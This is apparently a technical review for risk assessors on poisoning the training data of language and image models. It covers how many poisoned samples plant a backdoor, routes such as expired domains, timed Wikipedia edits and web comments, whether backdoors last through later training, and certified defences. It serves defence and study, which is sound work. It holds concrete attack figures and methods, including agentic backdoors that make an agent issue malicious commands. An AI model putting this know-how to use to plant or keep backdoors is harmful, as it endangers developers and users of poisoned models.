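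If general damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker with an endless supply of faulty code would still need to get enough of it into the final training set. For 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token dataset, that is 20 billion tokens. The 250-document result doesn't make the campaign more plausible, because it concerns a trigger that clean text doesn't contain. Faulty code could be more effective if all the errors concerned one rarely used programming library, since there would be little correct code to counteract them. Nightshade exploits a similar weakness when it attacks a single subject in an image generator.

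### What to assume for each goal

The table gives starting assumptions for an assessment. The figures are for samples that reach the training set, so an attacker who expects some not to reach it has to place more.

| Attacker's goal | What to assume | Starting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor in pretraining | A fixed number | 250 documents, tested up to 13 billion parameters |
| Simple backdoor in fine-tuning | A fixed number that depends on the model and training settings | 15 to 100 samples |
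| Complex backdoor in fine-tuning | A higher number, with the effect of share unsettled | About 1,000 samples for a hidden action by an agent |
| Error on one chosen input | Neither rule is established | The result of the closest experiment, with both number and share |
| General damage | A fixed share | About 1% or more |

The evidence is mixed for errors on one chosen input. When Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP with five times as many poisons at the same share of the data, they succeeded only half as often, though the two datasets also differed in other ways. The figure for general damage comes from the attacks that poisoned 1% of the data for SpamBayes and 2.5% for CIFAR-10.

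It's prudent to assume that a few hundred documents could plant a simple backdoor in a frontier model during pretraining, because no experiment has found that the number needed rises with scale. But none has tested models that large, so an assessor should record this as an assumption. A developer who found only 200 poisoned documents in a pretraining set could not conclude that the model had no backdoor, since some backdoors in the 250-document experiments had begun to appear by the time the models had seen about 125 poisoned documents.

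## Checking whether the attacker can get samples into the training data

If each sample an attacker places has probability p of ending up in the training set, the attacker has to place about n/p samples to get n of them included. For a simple pretraining backdoor, for example, n is 250 documents. In most experiments, researchers add the poisoned samples to the training data themselves, which in effect assumes that p = 1.

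*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that attackers can manipulate a language model's data "often unjustified". The researchers reviewed published attacks on every stage from pretraining to everyday use, and found that in most of them the attacker has access to at least part of the data. They argue that developers clean their datasets thoroughly and seldom disclose them. Meta, for example, filters the web text for its Llama models to remove unsafe and low-quality documents. Developers also supervise the production of their own instruction and preference data.

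Secrecy is the weakest of these barriers. An attacker who can't read a secret dataset may still be able to write on a public page that the developer's crawler will copy. The strength of the objection depends on the entry point and what the attacker must control to use it.

### Datasets distributed as lists of links

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much it would cost an attacker to get samples into the training data. It assumes the attacker has little money, little skill and no inside knowledge.

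Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because users receive different data from what the maintainer saw when compiling the list.

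"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found that, in each of the ten datasets it studied, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year by buying expired domains that had hosted them. LAION-400M lists 408 million images, so 0.01% of it is about 41,000. Even a new dataset can be exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and some of the domains hosting its images had already expired by the day of its release.

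This attacker controls the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the list. To test whether that was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images for each of 20 targets in a local copy of LAION-400M, then trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave six of ten targeted photographs the wrong label the researchers had chosen. The other ten targets were harmless pictures, and a filter for sexual images that relies on CLIP wrongly flagged nine of them. The domain names needed for each group of ten attacks would have cost at most $1,000.

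The researchers also bought a few lapsed domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an existing attack of this kind and found none. The only domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if any part of the file changes. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, and the most popular download program added an option to check them. In response to the study, LAION, the non-profit behind several of these datasets, computed hashes for its 5-billion-image collection in early 2023 and uses them in the cleaned version,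 Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). But three large datasets published after the study first appeared have no hashes.

Hashes protect only the users who enforce them, and enforcing them can mean discarding many images. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset called Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. A user who rejected every mismatch would lose over 60% of the images still available. Many mismatches can be harmless, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack does. Hashes also can't detect a swap made before the maintainer computed them.

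Reviewers for the conference that accepted the study objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked them. An assessor can determine whether a particular pipeline is exposed by finding out whether it downloads from a list of links and, if so, whether it discards files that fail an integrity check.

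### Wikipedia

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers usually train on periodic snapshots of it. Other editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit only needs to last until the snapshot program copies the page. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when a page would be copied to within about half an hour in most cases. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

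From these figures, the researchers conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. For Wikipedias in 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers worked only from edit histories and made no edits themselves.

If 6.5% of malicious edits end up in a snapshot, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in it would have to make about 3,800 edits while it was being compiled. Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans abusive accounts, so a campaign of that size would probably fail. An attacker who needed only a few articles on one subject would have a much better chance, and could try the same article more than once.

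Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy pages in random order, or delay each snapshot while trusted editors make corrections. A one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, cut the snapshots from two a month to one and began publishing files from a new export process (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The foundation recommends the new files because they are more stable, and does not mention poisoning. The old process still produces the file of current articles.

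The 6.5% estimate was made before these changes and may not apply to the new files. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities but don't make the timing harder to predict.

Developers can also get the text from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, which offers a fixed snapshot taken in May 2026. Nobody can add poisons to the snapshot now, but any that were present when it was taken are still there. Since April 2026, the service has also supplied a revert-risk score with data from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project. The score estimates how likely editors are to undo a change, and a developer could use it to leave out doubtful edits.

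An attacker doesn't need to time an edit that other editors accept. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 articles. These volunteers add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. Their edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's policies, so they aren't an attack, but they show that an organised group can place its chosen text in a source that nearly every developer uses without giving moderators a reason to object.

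The study's evidence that the edits influence models is weaker. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 passages from the edits and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the edits in each of five runs. For general questions about the same organisations, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, which is what chance would produce.

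Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign shapes how language models handle its subject. But the edits made up half of the fine-tuning data in their experiment, and they would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. The comparison passages were also not about animal welfare, so any text on that subject might have had the same effect as the edits.

In another test, a model trained only on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on animal-welfare text than one trained only on the unrelated passages. The abstract calls this text "held-out", but the methods section describes testing the models on the passages used for training. None of the experiments measured what a deployed chatbot says. One of the three researchers also belongs to the editing group.

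### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, investigated whether an attacker could reach this much larger part of the data by posting comments on websites that belong to other people. They split the inclusion probability into three factors:

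P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the earlier ones. The researchers estimated them in turn.

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
2. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the real comments with poisons, which were questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total. They then ran the program that Dolma 3 uses to extract plain text from a page's code. It kept 71.9% of the poisons.
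3. They put the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters, and 5.5% passed.

The third step combines several filters. The table follows a million crawled pages through the whole process.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Poisoned comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 7,000 |
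| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The inclusion probability comes to about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. An attacker who chose pages at random would have to try nearly 190,000 to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, and would be able to post comments on only about 6,300 of them.

These figures are averages. If each page passed or failed independently, the attacker would need about a tenth more attempts to be 95% sure of reaching 250. But the outcomes are linked, because a developer who strips comments from web pages before training removes every poisoned sample, however many the attacker has posted.

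The first factor is probably too high, because it includes every page with comments, whether or not the attacker could post there. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% accepted posts from people without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need more than 800,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data.

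The filtering results weaken the argument that cleaning keeps poisons out. Dolma 3's filters removed about 95% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a poison gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds to help them pass did not significantly raise their survival rate. This kind of cleaning doesn't detect the attack, but it does increase the number of comments an attacker has to post.

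Developers could remove some poisons much more effectively by having a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. A claim that one company was better than another survived in 65% of documents. Random characters, of the kind a backdoor might teach a model to produce, survived in 1.2%. The trigger for another type of backdoor survived in 6.7%.

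This makes it risky to combine the inclusion estimate with the 250-document threshold, as Graf and colleagues do. The threshold comes from experiments that trained models to produce gibberish, using documents that averaged about 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments in the inclusion test were fluent and under 40 words. The 190,000 attempts are therefore an estimate of how many it takes to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, and those pages might not be enough to plant the backdoor. Graf and colleagues' training experiments used comments that promote a claim and have no trigger.

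The estimate is also limited to one open pipeline, and large developers may crawl different pages or filter them more strictly. To avoid possible harm to the people who run and use live websites, the researchers tested posting comments only on private copies of WordPress, the most common system in their data, with its default settings. Real sites may have spam filters and moderators.

The calculation also starts with pages that the crawler has already saved, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker has posted. But an attacker who learned which kinds of page tend to pass the filters could do better than average. The 0.13% figure is a rough estimate for pipelines like Dolma 3, and it can't be assumed to hold for a developer whose crawler and filters are unknown.

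### Why advertisements fail

Buying ads is unlikely to get an attacker's samples into the training data. Ad networks automatically place a customer's material on thousands of websites, but Graf and colleagues found that it almost never becomes part of the text that a crawler collects.

Common Crawl saves the code that a website sends but doesn't run the scripts in it. An ad network fills the advertising slots on a page only when a visitor's browser runs those scripts, so the crawler saves the slots empty. Of over a million slots examined on 330,567 saved pages, about 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

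Some crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again with one that does. Most of the slots filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another website, and browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained text within the page itself. Advertisers had written none of this text, which consisted of topic suggestions generated by Google and stray fragments of code.

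The finding applies only to automated advertising. Graf and colleagues excluded sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own content. A crawler could collect these like any other article, but the attacker would need each publisher's agreement, which would be hard to get for thousands of sites.

### Shared fine-tuning data and shared models

An attacker who targets fine-tuning can publish a poisoned dataset or contribute samples to someone else's. The main uncertainty is whether the victim will choose that dataset, since this determines whether most of the poisons get in together or none do. The n/p formula doesn't help here, because adding more poisons has no effect if the victim never uses the dataset.

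Hashes offer little protection against a dishonest publisher, because they verify only that a file is the one the publisher released. Carlini and colleagues propose defences that assume maintainers are trustworthy, and acknowledge that a compromised maintainer could supply malicious captions or labels.

There is more reason to doubt that an attacker can get samples into post-training data, at least at large developers. He and colleagues point out that these companies produce and check this data under their own supervision. Smaller organisations that adapt an open model with public data are more exposed. He and colleagues argue that such datasets are small enough for their users to check, but checks missed most of the poisoned reasoning traces in the Thought-Transfer experiments.

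The attacker can also supply a finished model. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe attacks on the post-training supply chain of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. They warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer.

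An attack that uses a poisoned checkpoint is model poisoning, not data poisoning, so its success is weak evidence that a poisoned dataset would have worked.

A scan for malicious code would miss a backdoored checkpoint. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), such a model has in effect learned a conditional instruction, stored in its weights, and doesn't execute malicious code. A company that inspects its fine-tuning data but starts from a model of unknown origin could still inherit a backdoor from that model.

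### Contractors and insiders

An attacker who writes, labels or stores training data for the developer is the most likely to get samples into the dataset. A contractor's samples are included unless a reviewer rejects them. An employee who can change files after the last filter has run can add samples that no filter will check.

A single contractor may be able to plant a simple backdoor during fine-tuning, because it can take as few as 15 to 100 samples, and an annotator might well produce that many in the normal course of the job. Attacks that need a percentage of the data are harder. One attack on preference data needed about 5%. If twenty annotators did equal amounts of work, one of them would have to poison everything they submitted to reach that share. In a team of 200, ten would have to cooperate and do the same.

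It is hard to tell from public records how often this happens. Banerjee, a researcher on AI policy, suggests that the shortage of known sabotage cases may reflect survivorship bias, because nobody hears about the most successful operations and victims are reluctant to publicise them. The lack of reported cases is therefore not reassuring, but it isn't evidence that such attacks have happened.

The developer's controls are more informative. An assessor can find out how many samples one person can add or change without a second person seeing them, who can edit the data after filtering, and whether the developer records every change. If one employee can alter several hundred samples unobserved, the assessor should assume that an insider could insert enough poisoned samples to create a simple backdoor.

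## Checking whether the effect lasts through later training

An attacker who can reach only the pretraining data is trying to influence a model that its developer will train further. The later stages are usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference training, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

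The attacker doesn't know the example answers, the preferences or the scoring rule used in the later training stages, or even the chat template, which is the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. They also can't adjust the poisons, because pretraining is over by the time these stages begin.

### How clean training acts on a backdoor

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a single update on clean data affects an existing backdoor. The backdoor's loss is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output after the trigger. By the same approximation as in gradient matching, a clean step of size η changes this loss by about −η (g_b · g_c), where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and g_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. Unlike in gradient matching, the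 developer chooses the data, without knowing about the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the inner product is negative, strengthens it if positive, and has little effect if close to zero. A backdoor is therefore more likely to last if its loss starts low and the clean data doesn't raise it. When Zhan and colleagues varied the starting strength and held the other factor roughly constant, the backdoor's success rate after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest.

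In their main experiment, the attacker supplies a finished model, so this is model poisoning, but the same calculation applies to a backdoor that came from data. The backdoors in three coding agents initially worked 100% of the time. After 3,000 clean SFT updates, their success rate fell to 8% in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion. RL then changed these figures by at most one percentage point.

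One possible reason is that RL changes a model less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that, of the possible ways to solve a new task, RL tends towards those closest to the model's original behaviour, while SFT can end up far from it. RL also trains the model on its own answers. If no training task contains the trigger, nothing prompts the model to give the malicious output, so the scoring can't penalise it.

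Clean training can be much more effective at removing a backdoor when its data concerns the planted behaviour. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SFT data to plant a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero at every model size tested, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The preference data consisted of better and worse answers to harmful requests, so it trained the model against the behaviour directly, even without the trigger.

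That backdoor was inactive, but some trace of it remained. In a pipeline with RL, Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data that trains the scoring model. Neither the preference poison nor the SFT poison had much effect alone, but together they reactivated the backdoor.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer a reason for such traces. They trained models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but could still interpret input that followed those rules until fine-tuning had run for orders of magnitude longer. The time to suppress the output was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time to lose the underlying knowledge was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.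 A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly. A developer who sees no malicious output after fine-tuning therefore can't conclude that the model has forgotten the association.

### The first test from pretraining to chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, first released in 2024, were the first to poison pretraining and follow the effect through to a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with a poison budget of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They then trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO). The poisoned documents imitated chats in the templates of five public models, none of which matched the victim's template.

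The researchers tested four behaviours separately.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted; except in the smallest model, it leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Preferring one product, or a false answer, in comparisons | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |
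| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

With the budget in the last row, the models hadn't learned to answer harmful requests coherently even before safety training began, so the failure there doesn't show that safety training removes backdoors.

Gibberish, the easiest behaviour, also persisted with a budget of 0.001%, or a million tokens. The evidence on the others is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues counted an effect as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from a clean one, which is a lenient test. They also had no success rates from before SFT, so their results don't show how much of each effect SFT removed. Larger models seemed more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack, but the other attacks had no clear relation to model size.

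### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tried to plant an action instead of a piece of text. They wanted an agent that turns users' requests into terminal commands to issue a fixed malicious command when a trigger is present. The attacker knows nothing about the architecture, tokenizer, clean data or training recipe, and can only add documents that end up at random positions in the pretraining data.

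The researchers pretrained models from scratch with the Qwen3 architecture, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other is ordinary text that occurs in a particular organisation's work, so the victim's own request supplies it. They also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations are imitation conversations in which the agent responds to the trigger with the command, and declarations are ordinary prose documents that state the link between trigger and command as a fact.

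Declarations worked much better. The table gives their success rates after all three later stages at the 0.1% budget, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
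| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The ordinary trigger is the more serious threat in these results. Its effect was consistent in the largest model, where all three runs were between 88% and 97%. The averages for the middle model are much less reliable because its runs ranged from 24% to 84%. With demonstrations, the highest average was 3.2%.

SFT made this backdoor stronger. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger's success rate over 32 tries rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after SFT, then stayed within two points of that through DPO and RL. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the chat template. SFT also taught it to act as an agent, which the backdoor needed. The backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents already worked perfectly in the agent's own format, so SFT could only weaken it.

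The effect's stability through DPO and RL is limited evidence that it would last through longer training, because both stages were short. DPO used 9,369 pairs of answers and took less than half an hour on eight GPUs, and RL used 200 tasks. A commercial developer may do far more of both. Many developers also train on high-quality data between pretraining and SFT, a phase sometimes called midtraining, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poisons is unknown.

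The attack also used a large amount of poisoned data. Although 250 poisoned documents are enough to make a pretrained model produce gibberish, the finished agents never issued the command in five single runs with that number, across all three model sizes.

### A brand preference that faded

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many poisoned comments get into training data, also trained models to test the effects of such comments. Their poisoned comments praise one company over a competitor and have no trigger. The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then did supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data, but no preference training or RL.

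They scored each model on held-out questions by checking whether it assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's brand or to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, for a 0.1% budget.

| Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
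| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the models learned the preference about equally well, but the larger ones lost more of it during later training. The scores are based on 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of brands, so a gap of two or three points is only one or two questions. The downward trend with model size is more credible than any single score, because it also appeared with two other poison formats. In one of them, which had no labels marking question and answer, the effect fell from 9.0 points in the smallest model to zero in the largest.

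### Why the two trends differ

Hu and colleagues warn that continued scaling may make models more vulnerable, but the brand preference became less durable as models grew. General research on forgetting doesn't settle whether larger models retain more. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that larger models tend to forget less of their pretrained knowledge during instruction tuning, though they cite an earlier study that found the opposite. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting; forgetting depended more on the training objective, the data and the capability involved.

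Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries inflates the success rate, but it doesn't create the increase with model size. Between the smallest and largest models, the single-try rates for the ordinary trigger rose about 70-fold, while the 32-try rates rose 7-fold. The 32-try measure understates the increase because it can't go above 100%.

A brand preference affects ordinary questions, which resemble the chats in the SFT data, so training on that data has more chances to change it. The malicious command depends on a trigger that the clean data probably doesn't contain. This difference in behaviour could explain why one effect faded and the other didn't, but not why size had opposite effects in the two cases.

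The two tests also require different abilities. Even a model with 65 million parameters can assign a higher probability to one brand name than another. To issue the command, an agent must recognise the trigger in a new request and write a long string correctly. Larger models may be better at this, which would explain their higher success rates even if they retained the association no better than smaller models. Graf and colleagues could separate retention from this kind of skill because they used the same kind of score before and after SFT. Hu and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because their pretrained models hadn't learned the format of the test.

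Declarations require the model to act on something it has only read about. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an earlier test of this ability, in which models read descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German, and then had to behave like them. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions, but larger ones were better at acting on them, which fits the rise in success with declarations. Demonstrations don't require this step, and with them the ordinary trigger's success rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

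In the same experiments, repeating one sentence about each chatbot had no clear effect, while training on 300 paraphrases of each raised the largest model's accuracy from a baseline of 2% to 17%. Hu and colleagues combined 10,000 topics with 50 styles to write their declarations, whereas Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of brands and repeated them to fill the budget. If each text was about 50 tokens long, the smallest model was trained on each one about 1,300 times and the largest about 26,000 times. This repetition might have taught the larger models the wording more than the idea, making the preference easy for SFT to displace, but this is only a guess, because before SFT the preference extended to new questions equally well at every size.

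Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 59 for the middle one and 25 for the largest. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) presents evidence that longer pretraining makes models more fragile when later training changes their weights. The small models may therefore have lost more of the backdoor because they had trained for so long relative to their size. Graf and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter for every model size, so this can't explain their trend.

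Additional runs by Hu and colleagues weakly support this explanation. They trained each model size on about 25 tokens per parameter, with 50,000 declarations about the rare trigger. Success over 32 tries was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, so it no longer rose steadily with size. The middle model did more than twice as well as any of the three main runs at that size, which had about ten times as many poisons but trained on 100 billion tokens. However, each size was run only once, the attack's results vary greatly between runs, and the poisons' share of the data fell as the models grew.

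Zhang and colleagues' results count against any explanation based on a single factor. They also gave every model 100 billion tokens but saw no clear rise with model size in most of their attacks, so a fixed token count isn't enough to produce that rise. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of brands from this earlier study and measured preferences in nearly the same way. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that the preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a preference without a trigger doesn't always fade in larger models.

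### An experiment that could decide

The clearest test would plant both behaviours in the same models, so that they go through identical clean training. Each model would learn two brand preferences and two triggered commands, one of each from a few repeated conversations and the other from varied declarations. All four would get the same number of poisoned tokens.

The researchers would train models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, as Hu and colleagues did, then train the two smaller sizes again on 25 tokens per parameter, the ratio the largest model already has. Before and after each later stage, they would measure the probability each model assigns to the attacker's output, using a prompt format that the pretrained model can follow. They would also record whether the attack succeeds on a single try. The results would differ depending on which of the three remaining explanations is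 correct.

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Preferences fade more in larger models and commands don't, with either poison design |
| Poison design | Varied declarations last in larger models for both behaviours, and repeated conversations fade for both |
| Token count | Commands stop lasting better in larger models once every size has 25 tokens per parameter |

Based on the training times that Hu and colleagues report, the five pretraining runs would take about 3,200 hours on H200 GPUs, which are recent data-centre chips. Their results varied enough that each run would need to be done at least three times, which would take nearly 10,000 hours.

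Even a clear result would cover only models of up to 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers insert harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs and check which ones remain at the end. This would test persistence at the developer's own scale and with its own later training. Without such a test, an assessor has no good reason to assume that a model's size makes a pretraining backdoor more or less likely to last.

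## Choosing threat assumptions for a defence

A defender who wants to prove a guarantee can rightly assume an attacker who knows everything. Suppose the attacker can change at most n training samples, and let T be the set of all training sets they could produce. If J(D′) is the damage to a model trained on D′, the guarantee has the form

J(D′) ≤ c for every D′ in T

The attacker's knowledge affects which member of T they choose, but it can't add members to T. A bound that holds for every member of T therefore covers both an insider with a copy of the training code and a vandal who is guessing. It also stays valid if the architecture leaks or someone invents a better way to craft poisons.

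To rank risks, a defender has to estimate which member of T a real attacker would find and how likely anyone is to try it. The worst-case assumption leaves out both. An all-knowing attacker never uses the wrong proxy model, so gradient matching looks as dangerous to a company with a secret architecture as to one that publishes its design. In practice, a mismatched proxy can eliminate most of the attack's success. Secrecy gives no such protection against hand-written poisons. If the company with the secret architecture ranked the two threats equally, it would probably spend too much on defending against gradient matching.

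### Exact certification of small models

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in February 2026 looks for the most damaging member of T. It describes the whole experiment, from poisoning to testing, as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The main constraints are:

1. For each training sample i, a variable sᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes the sample and 0 if not, with Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ n.
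2. The weights after each update equal the previous weights minus the step size times the average gradient of the batch, including any poisons.
3. For each test sample, another 0-or-1 variable records the final model's prediction.

A solver then searches for the poisons that cause the most test errors. It tracks the damage from the best attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, that attack is proven to be the worst possible. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid guarantee, though it may be higher than the true worst case. The attacker is assumed to know everything, because the solver chooses the poisons after the starting weights, sample order and test set are fixed.

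Every model in the experiments was a single linear layer with at most 11 weights, trained on 80 to 320 samples. In a label-flipping test with 100 training samples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. There are 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

Faster methods are less exact. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) tracks the range of values that each weight could take during training. The resulting guarantee is sound, meaning that it never overstates the model's robustness, but the ranges can grow so wide that the guarantee becomes very weak. On the small datasets that Sosnin and colleagues used, methods of this kind could guarantee only 0% accuracy.

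### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can get guarantees for larger models by changing how the system is built. In Deep Partition Aggregation, introduced by Levine and Feizi, the developer splits the training data into S separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) explains that the data is split so that changing one label affects only one model. The rule for assigning samples to parts must ignore the labels, so that flipping a label can't move samples between parts.

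The proof grants the attacker complete control of any model that has trained on a single poison. Each such model can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the answer is certain to survive k poisons when

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Even if the models agree unanimously, a guarantee against 250 poisons therefore takes at least 501 models.

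Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, came close to that number. They divided 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. For at least half of the test requests, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid call. The ensemble of 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, though a developer with enough hardware could run the models in parallel.

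All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so the certificate doesn't cover poisons in the pretraining data. Extending it to pretraining would be much harder because each model would have so little data to train on. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models would give each about 520 million, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in the 250-document experiments trained on.

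The proof also assumes that one poison is enough to corrupt a model, which those experiments suggest is far too pessimistic. If each of the 501 models needed 250 poisons of its own to learn a backdoor, an attacker would need about 63,000 to control a majority, rather than 251. No one has tested this, but a smaller experiment by Ghitu and Wicker also suggests that voting protects better than the proof guarantees. They poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla, and compared a single model with an ensemble of 20. The certificate for 20 models covers at most nine poisons, far fewer than they used. Voting still reduced the attack's success rate in every case, and in the case where the attack worked best, the rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%.

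### What differential privacy guarantees against 250 poisons

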